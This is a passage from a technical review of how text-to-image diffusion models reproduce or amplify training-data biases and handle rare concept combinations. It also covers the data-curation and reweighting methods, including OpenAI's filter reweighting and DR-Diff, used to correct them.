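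At the best point in training, the frequencies of clear-cut attributes, such as wearing glasses, changed by an average of 0.71 percentage points for the faces and 0.98 for the clothes. For graded attributes, such as looking young or having a big nose, the averages were 3.25 and 4.73 percentage points. Random samples of 10,000 real images differed from the full set by much less, so chance does not explain the changes.

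The larger changes for graded attributes need not mean that the model learned them worse. A classifier gives each face a score for "young" and then applies a threshold. If the generated faces have slightly different scores, the share above the threshold changes by roughly

$$\Delta(\text{share}) \approx (\text{density of faces at the threshold}) \times (\text{average shift in score}).$$

Suppose the scores have a standard normal distribution and shift by 0.1. If the threshold is in the middle, where the density is 0.40, the share of images above it changes by 4 percentage points. If the scores instead form two groups and the threshold lies in the valley between them, where the density might be 0.02, the same shift changes the share by only 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues found that the share changed more for attributes with many faces near the threshold. Slight skin smoothing that is invisible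 in any one picture could therefore noticeably change the proportion of people classified as young.

Their averages use absolute values, so they measure all departures from the data, including those that make the generated images more balanced. They are evidence of small learning errors in general, but they do not show a consistent tendency towards the majority.

In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) report that diffusion models tend to amplify bias in their training data. They trained models on CelebA without labels and varied the network's depth, measured by the number of blocks that compress the image into more abstract features. In the training data, 41.68% of the faces are male.

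| Encoding blocks | Male share of generated faces (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40.33 |
| 3 | 39.18 |
| 4 | 37.22 |
| 5 | 30.36 |
| 6 | 28.85 |

With 10,000 generated images, chance alone would move the share by about one point. To check that depth rather than size was responsible, the researchers trained a two-block model with nearly as many parameters as the six-block one, and its share was 40.85%. They saw the same trend on sets of handwritten sixes and nines, where one digit made up between 60% and 90% of the training images.

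A drop of 12.8 points is hard to reconcile with the results of Zhang and colleagues. Their average of 0.71 points across clear-cut attributes includes gender, which makes a change of that size in gender practically impossible. They also found larger changes in a small diffusion model than in a large one, although they varied the network's width rather than its depth. Both studies used the same faces and no guidance, so the results probably differ because of the architecture, the training or how the generated faces were labelled. Depth may well have mattered in the models that Hakemi and colleagues trained, but the evidence is too weak to expect the same effect in every deep model.

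Their explanation is also less well supported than their measurements. They compare image generation to recalling memories and argue that abstract features merge neighbouring memories into one, which then takes on the class of the majority. For example, if each block of four neighbouring points on a map takes the most common colour among them, a colour that covers 70% of the map will cover more after each round. But nothing in the denoising loss requires this majority rule. The mode interpolation experiments also suggest a different outcome, because a smoother score there placed samples in the gaps between groups. And the deeper models produced more varied images by a standard measure of visual difference, which would be unexpected if they were simply dropping minorities.

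*When does Observational Data Teach Latent Dynamics?* (ICLR 2026) gives a more general account. It studies hidden control parameters, which are quantities that shape the data but that the model never observes directly. Its examples are the speed of planned movements, the total energy of a simulated double pendulum, and the speaking rate of synthetic speech. The loss rewards realistic data but does not measure whether the hidden parameter has the right distribution. Across tasks and architectures, generated samples departed from that distribution in consistent ways, which the paper calls control misalignment.

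The paper traces the problem to small errors in the data that turn into a systematic error when one works back to the hidden parameter. A moving object's kinetic energy shows how this can happen. It depends on the square of the velocity, so if a generator adds an unbiased random error $e$ to the velocity $v$, the average of the squared velocity becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v+e)^2\big] = v^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e).$$

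The velocities are right on average, but the average energy is always too high. A minimal artificial system built to test the mechanism confirmed it by producing the same kind of drift.

None of the three real-world examples involves images, so the paper does not show that image models generate the wrong share of men. But age in a photograph resembles a hidden parameter, because the model is given only pixels and someone has to infer age from them. The threshold effect in the face classifier is the same kind of problem, because small errors in the picture become a consistent error in the count.

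### What an audit can attribute to the data

Audits of finished models usually have access only to the output. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. Each model generated three pictures of each of 100 everyday objects. Other networks then captioned and classified the pictures, and the researchers computed three measures:

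- Distribution bias records how unevenly the objects that nobody asked for are distributed. A model that keeps adding the same few things scores as more biased.
- Hallucination compares the objects in the prompt with those in the caption, and counts both additions and omissions.
- The miss rate is the share of pictures in which a classifier does not recognise the requested object.

General-purpose models became less biased over the period by these measures, while models tuned for artistic styles were considerably more biased. The audit covers far more models than the experiments above and applies the same prompts and measures to all of them, so it is useful for spotting trends and outliers.

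Its definition of bias is very broad, however. If a prompt mentions only an apple, an image of an apple hanging from a tree counts as a hallucination. A model tuned to draw cartoons may have a high miss rate because the classifier doesn't recognise cartoon apples. Vice and colleagues acknowledge that this may be by design. The prompts ask for objects, so we can learn little from the scores about how the models depict men and women.

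The audit also can't show how much of a model's score comes from its training data, because it doesn't compare the output with that data. The models also differ in their training images, captions, text encoders and architectures. In some models, part of the bias may come from training on images generated by earlier models, or from tuning against a reward model. Vice and colleagues suggest that better data partly explains the decline in bias among general-purpose models, but better text encoders could produce the same trend.

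Measuring bias inside the model is useful only if the baseline is sound. In *Generated Bias*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) tried to separate the bias of the text encoder from that of the diffusion stage in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2. They used CLIP to measure how closely an occupation or activity is associated with men or women, first in the text and then in the generated images, and concluded that the diffusion stage adds bias. Their amplification measure divides associations that involve images by the association in the text alone, so it becomes very large when the text is nearly neutral. For gymnastics it was about 26 in both models, although the image and text associations differed by only 0.05. The calculation doesn't use the training images, so it measures amplification only relative to the text encoder.

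To attribute bias to the training data, researchers need a comparison in which only the data change. They could train two models with the same architecture and procedure, one on the original faces and one on a balanced set, then sample both with the same settings and label the images with the same classifier. Outsiders can rarely run this experiment on commercial systems, but they can compare a base model with its fine-tuned version if the developer publishes both. If the same prompts and sampler settings give 10% female engineers before fine-tuning and 4% after, the fine-tuning caused the drop, but this comparison doesn't show whether the new images, their captions or the training procedure was responsible.

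## Prompts that ask for combinations rare in training

Image models generate mostly male engineers partly because the prompt doesn't specify gender. But a prompt can also specify a rare combination, such as "horse riding an astronaut". Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, produced an astronaut on a horse for that prompt. Horses, astronauts and riding are all common in its training captions, but horses riding astronauts are rare.

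### From words to a condition

The text encoder produces one vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each vector also depends on the other tokens, so "horse" can get one vector as the rider and another as the mount. The denoising network takes in these vectors through attention. For each location $i$ in the partly denoised image it computes a query $q_i$, and for each token $j$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Token $j$ then has the weight

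$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{m})}$$

at location $i$, where $m$ is the length of the query, and the location receives the mixture $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. The weights at a location sum to 1, so a larger weight for one word leaves less for the others.

"Astronaut riding a horse" and "horse riding an astronaut" contain the same words, so the denoising network can distinguish them only by differences between the vectors the encoder produces for them. If those differences are small, the network will tend to produce the kind of picture that usually accompanied similar vectors in training.

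### What training frequency explains

Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, measured how well training frequency predicts whether Stable Diffusion 2.1's images match their prompts. They parsed about a tenth of the model's training captions and counted triads of subject, verb and object, such as (astronaut, ride, horse). They generated images for about 769 triads, and five people rated how well each image matched its prompt, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then regressed the ratings on the log counts of the requested triad, the reversed triad, and each word in each role.

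Among triads whose reversal never occurred in the captions, ratings were 0.31 higher for each tenfold increase in count. The correlation was 0.42, so count accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in ratings. Of the 26 prompts with counts above 100, 18 succeeded, meaning they were rated at least 0.75.

The later web version of Lovering and Pavlick's *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* finds no strong evidence that "horse riding an astronaut" fails because "astronaut riding a horse" is common. The original abstract claimed that the common order makes models worse at the rare one, but the detailed results are weaker. When only the reversed triad occurred in the captions, its count had no statistically detectable effect. When both orders occurred and the prompt used the rarer one, the effect was negative but not significant. The effect was clear only for prompts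 in the more common order.

The words' usual roles predicted failure better. When the requested triad never occurred, ratings were lower if the noun in object position was often a subject elsewhere. Astronauts are presumably subjects in captions more often than objects, which would make it hard to draw an astronaut being ridden. The regression treats five ratings of one image as separate observations, which makes all of these effects look more certain than they are.

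On average, the difference between the two orders was smaller than the famous example suggests. When both orders occurred in the captions, prompts in the more common order scored 0.50 and those in the rarer order scored 0.46. Stable Diffusion 2.1 handled relations poorly in either order. Lovering has since said that reinforcement learning with direct feedback on such errors apparently helped newer models, though he expects the same problems to persist in less obvious forms.

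### When familiar companions get in the way

Models can also fail to combine two concepts when no roles are reversed. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues call this a contextual contradiction in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (CVPR 2026). Concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the model associates A with a third concept C that conflicts with B. For example, given "a butterfly is in a bee's hive", the image model FLUX.1 often draws a butterfly on a flower. A butterfly can be in a hive, but the model associates butterflies with flowery meadows, which conflict with the inside of a hive.

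Hypothetical numbers show how a prompt for a butterfly in a hive can produce a flower instead. Suppose flowers and hives are equally common settings overall, butterfly pictures show flowers 200 times as often as hives, and pictures with "hive" in the caption show hives 20 times as often as flowers. A network that treated the two words as independent evidence would favour the flower by 200 to 20, or ten to one. Training on many pictures of butterflies in hives would correct this, but hardly any exist.

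Huberman and colleagues looked for these associations in attention maps, which show how much weight a word has in each part of the image. In "a howling wolf", the word "howling" had a large weight at the mouth and at the moon, which the prompt doesn't mention. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" had weight around the hand, but "writing" had more, and the model drew a pen. The maps are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because the large weight may not be what causes the pen to appear.

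Changing the prompt midway tests this more directly. With "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the first denoising steps already produced a night sky with a moon, and later steps didn't remove it. Starting with a dog and a bird and then switching to the original prompt produced a wolf and a bat in daylight. The first steps fix the layout and lighting, while an animal's identity can still change later. However, the substitute has to suit the layout. Starting with a rat instead of a bird left nothing flying in the scene and produced a sitting wolf with bat wings.

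### Changing the prompt during denoising

Huberman and colleagues turned this into a method called stage-aware prompting, which needs no retraining:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, receives the user's prompt together with instructions and 20 worked examples.
2. It writes a short explanation of any contradiction.
3. It writes up to three substitute prompts and assigns each to a range of denoising steps.
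4. The image model runs its usual 50 steps, with the assigned prompt as the condition at each one.

For "a lion is doing a handstand", the schedule was as follows.

| Steps | Prompt in use | What it mainly settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A man is doing a handstand in the park | Pose and layout |
| 5–6 | A man in a lion costume is doing a handstand in the park | Rough shape of the animal |
| 7–50 | A lion is doing a handstand in the park | Identity and detail |

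The full prompt has to be introduced at roughly the right step. In a test with a tent inside a bedroom, using it from step 1 left the contradiction in place, and introducing it at step 14 changed only fine details. Moving the boundaries by one step made almost no difference.

Huberman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of prompts. Whoops! contains 500 prompts that defy common sense, Whoops-Hard contains 100 particularly difficult prompts from Whoops!, and ContraBench contains 40 contradictory prompts of their own. GPT-4o graded each image from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the grades by 20. The table also includes R2F, an earlier method that alternates between rare and frequent descriptions without matching them to stages of denoising.

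| Model | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 78.85 | 44.30 | 57.16 |
| FLUX.1, stage-aware | 85.10 | 62.13 | 66.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 82.63 | 55.73 | 57.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, R2F | 83.50 | 57.06 | 59.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, stage-aware | 85.87 | 64.40 | 65.33 |

The gain for FLUX.1 is almost a full grade on the hard prompts and about a third of a grade on the whole set. GPT-4o both wrote the substitute prompts and graded the images, so an error in how it understood a prompt could have gone unnoticed. This is less of a worry because 61 people, in a study with 24 prompts, judged the stage-aware image more accurate than plain FLUX.1's in 81% of comparisons and more accurate than Stable Diffusion 3.0's in 70%.

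Most of the benefit depends on the language model's reasoning. Without the written explanation, the score on the hard prompts fell from 62.13 to 46.46, barely above plain FLUX.1. The method also couldn't produce a glove with six fingers or a cat's shadow facing the wrong way, because rewording doesn't help with counts and orientations that the image model can't control.

### Concepts that models leave out or overdo

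Testing odd prompts finds only the failures that someone thought to look for. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) started instead from 10,000 captioned web images. They gave the captions to four older models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky), so that every model generated a counterpart to each real image.

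To compare the images, they first converted each into features with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled photographs. A sparse autoencoder then expressed the features as a combination of a few items from a list of 32,000. It learns this list by trying to reconstruct the features from as few items as possible. Many items correspond to something recognisable, such as palm trees, so the researchers call them concepts. If $z_k$ is the strength of concept $k$ in an image, their measure is

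$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\text{mean } z_k \text{ in generated images} - \text{mean } z_k \text{ in real images}\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A value of 0.5 means equal strength. Below 0.1 a concept counts as suppressed, and above 0.9 as exaggerated.

The models suppressed bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated wood textures in the background, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. Suppression was more common in every model. All four models failed on the white space, even when the caption asked for it, whereas only Kandinsky left out pans. The values for the two versions of Stable Diffusion correlated at 0.82, but those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky, so many blind spots are specific to particular models rather than general to web images. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on human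 preferences came closer to the real images than the original.

The measure compares average strength, which isn't quite the same as frequency, so shadows could score high because they are darker rather than because more animals have them. The cut-offs also depend on the scale of $z_k$. A value of 0.1 requires a difference of 2.2 between the means, so a concept present in 1% of real images and in no generated ones would need an average strength of 220 where it appears to count as suppressed. Bohacek and colleagues also interpret $\delta$ as a ratio of probabilities, but their two formulas have opposite signs, so it is safer to read $\delta$ as a comparison of strengths.

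Rare concepts tended to show larger discrepancies than common ones, which is consistent with models learning rare concepts less well. Incomplete captions may also contribute. If a photograph contains a bird feeder that its caption doesn't mention, a model prompted with that caption can leave the feeder out and still follow the prompt correctly.

### The famous prompt today

Current systems can draw a horse riding an astronaut. The news site The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT image model matches Google's Nano Banana Pro* that OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro both managed it, while OpenAI's previous model did not. GPT-Image-1.5 came out in December 2025 (Willison's software blog, *The new ChatGPT Images is here*, 2025). The Decoder's prompt was much longer than "a horse riding an astronaut". It described the astronaut as a living saddle and stated twice that the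 horse was the rider.

The Decoder also wrote that the models definitely hadn't seen such a scene in training. That is doubtful, because researchers and journalists have discussed the prompt since at least 2023. Later training data may well include those discussions and people's attempts at the picture, so the triad (horse, ride, astronaut) is probably less rare than it was. Developers also know the prompt and can check new models against it before release.

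Suppose one model can draw any reversal of roles, another has learned only "a horse riding an astronaut", and both draw that prompt correctly in 90% of attempts. A correct picture then provides no evidence about which model drew it. A new prompt, such as "a violin playing a cellist", could help distinguish them. If the first model succeeded in 90% of attempts and the second in 20%, one correct picture would multiply the odds in favor of the first model by 4.5. Failure on the famous prompt would still count against a model, since its developers had ample opportunity to fix it.

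People have responded by making the prompt harder. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture that ChatGPT Images 2.0 had made from a reader's request for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. This picture is better evidence than one made from the original prompt, because the full combination was probably new. But it is a single picture that someone chose to share, with no record of how many attempts failed.

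### Tests with less familiar prompts

Results from larger tests are more mixed. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,092 scenarios in three versions. The first follows ordinary science, the second changes a law of nature and describes the visible result, and the third changes the law but leaves the result for the model to work out. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with Google's Gemini-3-Pro as the judge.

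| Model | Ordinary | Changed law, result described | Changed law, result left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Every model scored lower when the prompt contradicted experience, and the two open models at the bottom of the table dropped much more than the others. Nano Banana Pro's lead may be partly an artefact, because the judge, Gemini-3-Pro, is closely related to it and also wrote the scenarios. With a judge from another company, Nano Banana Pro scored 0.67 in the middle column and GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.66.

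Simply placing two unlikely things together is now a smaller problem. Lei and colleagues matched 113 rare pairs of concepts with common pairs and tested ten open models. Scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 for common pairs and from 0.80 to 0.90 for rare ones. They also replaced the key nouns with descriptions in the prompts that changed a law and described the result, which raised scores by 0.01 to 0.09. The nouns seem to bring in unwanted associations, but most of the difficulty has other causes.

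Automatic judges can share the generators' bias toward common combinations. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) describes a vision-language model that had to distinguish a boy guiding a parent from a parent guiding a boy, and that followed its learned bias instead of the picture. The judges that Lei and colleagues used also agreed less with people on the counterfactual prompts than overall.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested newer systems on 801 prompts chosen to be hard. One group of prompts describes scenes that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating because it came last. On this group, Nano Banana Pro scored 27.8%, Seedream 5.0 Pro 24.1% and GPT-Image-2.5 23.0% under the strict score, which counts an image only if it meets every requirement. Unusual prompts therefore remain a problem for these systems, though the figures don't measure how often they fail on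 ordinary requests.

### Scale, captions and prompt rewriting

OpenAI's successive models improved steadily on the same group of prompts, scoring 7.0, 10.1, 14.0 and 23.0%. Outsiders can't tell how much of this gain comes from scale, because the company may have changed the captions, the tuning and the handling of prompts at the same time. Open models allow a cleaner comparison. Hu and colleagues tested the Sana model at 0.6, 1.6 and 4.8 billion parameters, and the strict scores over all prompts were 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0%. The scores did not rise consistently with size, although a real improvement might not show in scores this close to zero.

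Better text conditioning helps models depict relations between objects. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), Qwen-Image scored 80.0 on prompts with several relations, 82.5 with matched natural-language descriptions, and 87.7 with the paper's own form of text condition. These prompts test complex scenes more than improbable ones, such as a horse on an astronaut, so the gain may not carry over to improbable scenes.

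Rewriting the prompt can make a large difference if the rewriter is capable enough. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-Image-2.5's overall strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote its prompts. A specialised rewriter, PromptEnhancer, reached only 15.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score from 23.0 to 33.0% on prompts that contradict common sense and from 6.5 to 55.8% on prompts that require a calculation, but the score for spatial reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5%. The rewriter can work out what the picture should contain, but the image model still has to place everything correctly.

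Developers still treat role reversals as a special case. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes an image system with written instructions for scenes in which a small animal chases a larger one. The rewritten prompt must describe only the pursuer as intending to catch the other animal, and only the target as alarmed.

Image models sometimes draw things that a prompt mentions but doesn't ask them to show. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, wrote 698 prompts that mention something without asking for it to appear in the scene. For "the coach is as fierce as a tiger", Google's Gemini put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. The eight systems tested, including GPT-Image-1.5 and the original Nano Banana, made such errors in 41 to 73% of images. The commercial systems had largely learned to handle words like "without", with errors in at most 12% of images,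 but not comparisons, beliefs or hidden objects.

Those rates overstate the problem in everyday use. Except for the negation prompts, Huang and colleagues kept a prompt only if Gemini had failed on it at least once in three attempts. This selection probably raised the error rate most for Nano Banana, which is a Gemini model and made errors in 95% of images with hidden objects.

The image model's attention weights suggest why rewriting a prompt has limits. A word that was only mentioned had almost as much weight as one that was requested, while cue words that should have kept it out of the image had less weight than ordinary words. Rewriting reduced the errors mainly when the rewriter removed the word. That works for the tiger, because "a fierce coach" has the same meaning, but not for the horse and the astronaut, which both have to stay in the prompt.

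## Correcting the correlation through data curation and training

Developers can correct for a lopsided training set by changing which images it contains, how heavily each image is weighted, or the training loss. Filtering requires the least information, because a developer can remove violent pictures without knowing anyone's age or gender. But it can create a new imbalance.

### How a filter changed the share of women

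OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company prepared the data for its image generator. OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise violent and sexual images, and set them to miss as few as possible. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break any rule.

OpenAI then trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with identical settings, the first on the full dataset and the second on the filtered one. Any systematic difference between their images must therefore come from the filter. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspects that web images show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have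 been biased.

These averages are too small to explain the change among the CEOs. If women made up 20% of the CEOs in the data, removing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would lower the share of women to 18.6%. Either the filter removed far more women from certain kinds of picture, or the generator amplified the change.

OpenAI's remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of image that the filter had thinned out. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one, and counting each dog's training loss twice restores the balance. To do this without naming the categories, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each remaining image the weight

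$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the image counts four times.

The classifier had to be fairly weak for this to work. If a filter removes 5% of the images, every remaining image is in both datasets, so a perfect classifier would give them all the same weight of 0.95 and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that recognises only broad categories. This classifier raises the weight of the remaining pictures of women because they resemble the removed ones. The correction restores the number of women but not the variety of the pictures that the filter removed.

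With the weights included, the changes in the frequencies of "man" and "woman" in the captions shrank to about 1% in either direction, though this doesn't measure bias in generated images. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights and reports that it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on prompts that had earlier shown bias, but gives no numbers. The goal was only to undo the filter's effect, so the unfiltered model's tendency to generate male CEOs remained.

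Removing duplicates changes the proportions too, since an image that occurs twenty times has twenty times the influence on training. OpenAI removed almost a quarter of its dataset this way to stop the model from reproducing training images, and human raters slightly preferred the resulting model. OpenAI's account doesn't include the effect on the share of women.

The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for this model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. This enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against generating women. Without further correction, DALL·E 3 tended to show people who looked white, female and young. The card doesn't establish how much of this tendency comes from the filters, because DALL·E 3 also differed from its predecessor in many other ways.

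### Audits of web-scale datasets

Filters that don't target people's attributes can also change who appears in a dataset. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audited a predictor that developers use to select attractive images from LAION, Stable Diffusion's training collection. One popular subset contains only images with a predicted score of at least 6.5. This cutoff was more likely to keep images whose captions mention women, Hindus or Christians, and more likely to remove those whose captions mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims.

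An aesthetic filter thus favoured women, whereas OpenAI's filter for explicit content removed them. A developer who applied both might end up with similar numbers of men and women, but the remaining women would be those in conventionally attractive, inoffensive pictures. The audit counts words in captions, which mention gender unevenly, so its results may differ from a count of the people shown.

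Developers can't simply stop filtering. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 because a researcher had identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes. That paper audits another common filter, which uses CLIP to keep images that match their captions. Earlier work it cites gives hypothetical examples in which a racist or misogynist caption would pass this test and a reasonable one would fail.

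To rebalance people's attributes directly, a developer first needs to know them. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to detect about 200 million people in 108 million images and label each with a perceived gender and ethnicity. The labels came from classifiers trained on images for which three vision-language models had agreed. In a check against human annotators, the gender classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes guessed a gender from clothing where the annotators chose "unclear". The ethnicity labels were much less certain. Agreement between the classifier and people was 0.638, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but two people agreed only slightly more, at 0.654.

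Using these labels, Girrbach and colleagues counted how often each gender appears in images whose text mentions a given category of person. A linear fit on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This suggests that rebalancing the data could remove much of the bias, but the result is a correlation across categories. Measuring how much rebalancing removes would require training a model on the rebalanced data. The remaining 30–40% could come from measurement error, captions, training or sampling.

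### Importance weights for the face dataset

Once every image has labels, a developer can calculate how much each should count. Let $c$ be a combination of age and gender. The importance weight and the weighted loss are

$$w(c) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(c)}{p_{\text{train}}(c)}, \qquad L_w(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[w(c)\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\|^2\Big].$$

Each combination $c$ has the coefficient $p_{\text{train}}(c)\,w(c) = p_{\text{target}}(c)$ in the expected loss, so the result is the expected loss under the target distribution. The face dataset needs only two weights, $0.25/0.475 = 0.526$ for the majority cells and $0.25/0.025 = 10$ for the minority cells.

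| Combination | Images | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young woman | 4,750 | 0.526 | 2,500 |
| Old man | 4,750 | 0.526 | 2,500 |
| Young man | 250 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Old woman | 250 | 10 | 2,500 |

The price is a noisier estimate of the loss. A standard measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted images that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{9{,}500 \times 0.526^2 + 500 \times 10^2} \approx 1{,}900.$$

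The effective sample size is therefore about 19% of the 10,000 images. With training batches of 64, about 4% of batches would contain no minority faces, while others would contain several, each with a weight of 10. Drawing images in proportion to their weights makes the batches more even, but each picture of an old woman then appears 19 times as often as each picture of an old man, which makes it easier for the network to memorise.

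Capping the weights is a common compromise. A cap of 5 roughly doubles the effective sample to 3,700 images, but the model would learn that a third of old people are women instead of half.

The weights also depend on the labels being right. If a classifier got the gender wrong in 3% of faces, 37% of the images labelled "old woman" would show men, because old men far outnumber old women in the data. Weights calculated from these labels would raise women to only 32% of the old faces. Weighting also increases the frequency of anything else the rare images share. If all 250 old women were photographed in one retirement home, its curtains would become a common background for old women.

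The effect of weighting depends on which labels the network receives. When the gender label is hidden, weighting changes the ratio of men to women for "old" from 95:5 to 50:50. When the network receives both labels, the best prediction doesn't depend on how often each combination appears in training, so weighting doesn't change it. If such a network already draws old women well, the developer can produce a balanced set without weights by choosing the gender label at random. If it draws them badly, weighting can still help by making those errors count more in training.

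Reweighting cannot fix a cell that has no images. If the data contain no old women, the weight $w = 0.25/0$ is undefined, and there is no image to apply it to. Changing the weights of the other three cells doesn't help either, because every old face would still be male. The developer has to find new pictures of old women, generate them (which brings its own problems), or make an assumption about how age and gender combine.

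### A different weight at each noise level

A weight of 10 makes sense for a clean picture of an old woman, but after heavy noise the picture could just as well have been of anyone. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the training and target distributions after noise has been added, without any labels. Their ratio is the average weight of the training images that could have produced the noisy one:

$$w_t(x_t) = \frac{q_t(x_t)}{p_t(x_t)} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(c) \mid x_t\big].$$

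The averaged weight is close to 0.526 or 10 for a clear image and equals 1 for pure noise. Averaging makes the weights vary less, so the effective sample size never falls below 19% of the actual sample size and approaches 100% at the heaviest noise.

Simply multiplying the ordinary loss by $w_t(x_t)$ would achieve little, because a weight that depends only on the noisy image doesn't change the best prediction for that image. The correction has to enter the score:

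$$\nabla \log q_t(x_t) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log w_t(x_t).$$

The added term points towards noisy images that are more common in the target than in the training data. A developer could estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish noisy training images from noisy images in a small balanced set. Like OpenAI's classifier, this avoids labelling the whole training set. However, the correction uses the classifier's gradient, which can be poor even if the classifier's predictions are accurate.

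### DR-Diff

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, 2026) proposes DR-Diff, which fine-tunes a trained model because retraining a large model for every new target would be expensive. The method needs a label for every image and at least some training images of every combination of attributes. It also assumes that the recorded attributes account for the whole spurious association.

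The developer first calculates the weights. In the face example, they are $\hat w = \hat P(\text{age})/\hat P(\text{age} \mid \text{gender})$, which again gives 0.526 and 10. With many attributes, a classifier has to estimate the denominator, and it would be overconfident about images it was trained on. The developer avoids this by cross-fitting, which means splitting the data into five parts and calculating the weights for each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

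Fine-tuning then starts from a copy of the original model and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a training image with its labels, a noise level and some noise $\varepsilon$, and mix the image with the noise.
2. Let the original model, which stays frozen, predict the noise. Call its prediction $e$.
3. Look up the weight $\hat w$ for the image's labels.
4. Compute the pseudo-target $\tilde\varepsilon = e + \eta\,\hat w\,(\varepsilon - e)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
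5. Adjust the copy so that its own prediction moves closer to $\tilde\varepsilon$.

Suppose that for one pixel the true noise is 1.0, the original model predicts 0.4, and $\eta$ is 0.1. For an old woman, the pseudo-target is $0.4 + 0.1 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 1.0$, which equals the true noise. For an old man, it is 0.43, almost the same as the original prediction. The copy therefore learns from the rare images and otherwise stays close to the original model.

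The step size must not be too large. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the best possible prediction. If the copy fits the pseudo-target perfectly, its remaining error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{DR}} - \varepsilon^* = (1 - \eta \hat w)(e - \varepsilon^*).$$

The squared error is therefore multiplied by $(1-\eta\hat w)^2$, which is below 1 only if $\eta \hat w$ is between 0 and 2. Since the largest weight in the face example is 10, $\eta$ must be below 0.2.

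| Step size $\eta$ | Squared error left, majority cells | Squared error left, minority cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.19 | 81% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 225% |

Sakurai and Yamanishi call the method "pseudo-doubly robust". In statistics, a doubly robust estimate combines two models and is correct if either of them is. DR-Diff's properties are weaker. If the original model is perfect, wrong weights leave the average pseudo-target at $\varepsilon^*$, but large weights amplify the random noise in individual pseudo-targets.

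If the original model is wrong but the weights are right, the pseudo-target moves the prediction in the correct direction without making it correct. Any positive weight would give the same direction. The guarantee that the error falls needs only the upper limit on $\eta\hat w$, so it holds even for random weights. Dividing the copy's change by $\eta\hat w$ would in principle recover $\varepsilon^*$, but Sakurai and Yamanishi avoid this because it is numerically unstable. For majority faces at $\eta = 0.1$, it would multiply every error in the copy by 19.

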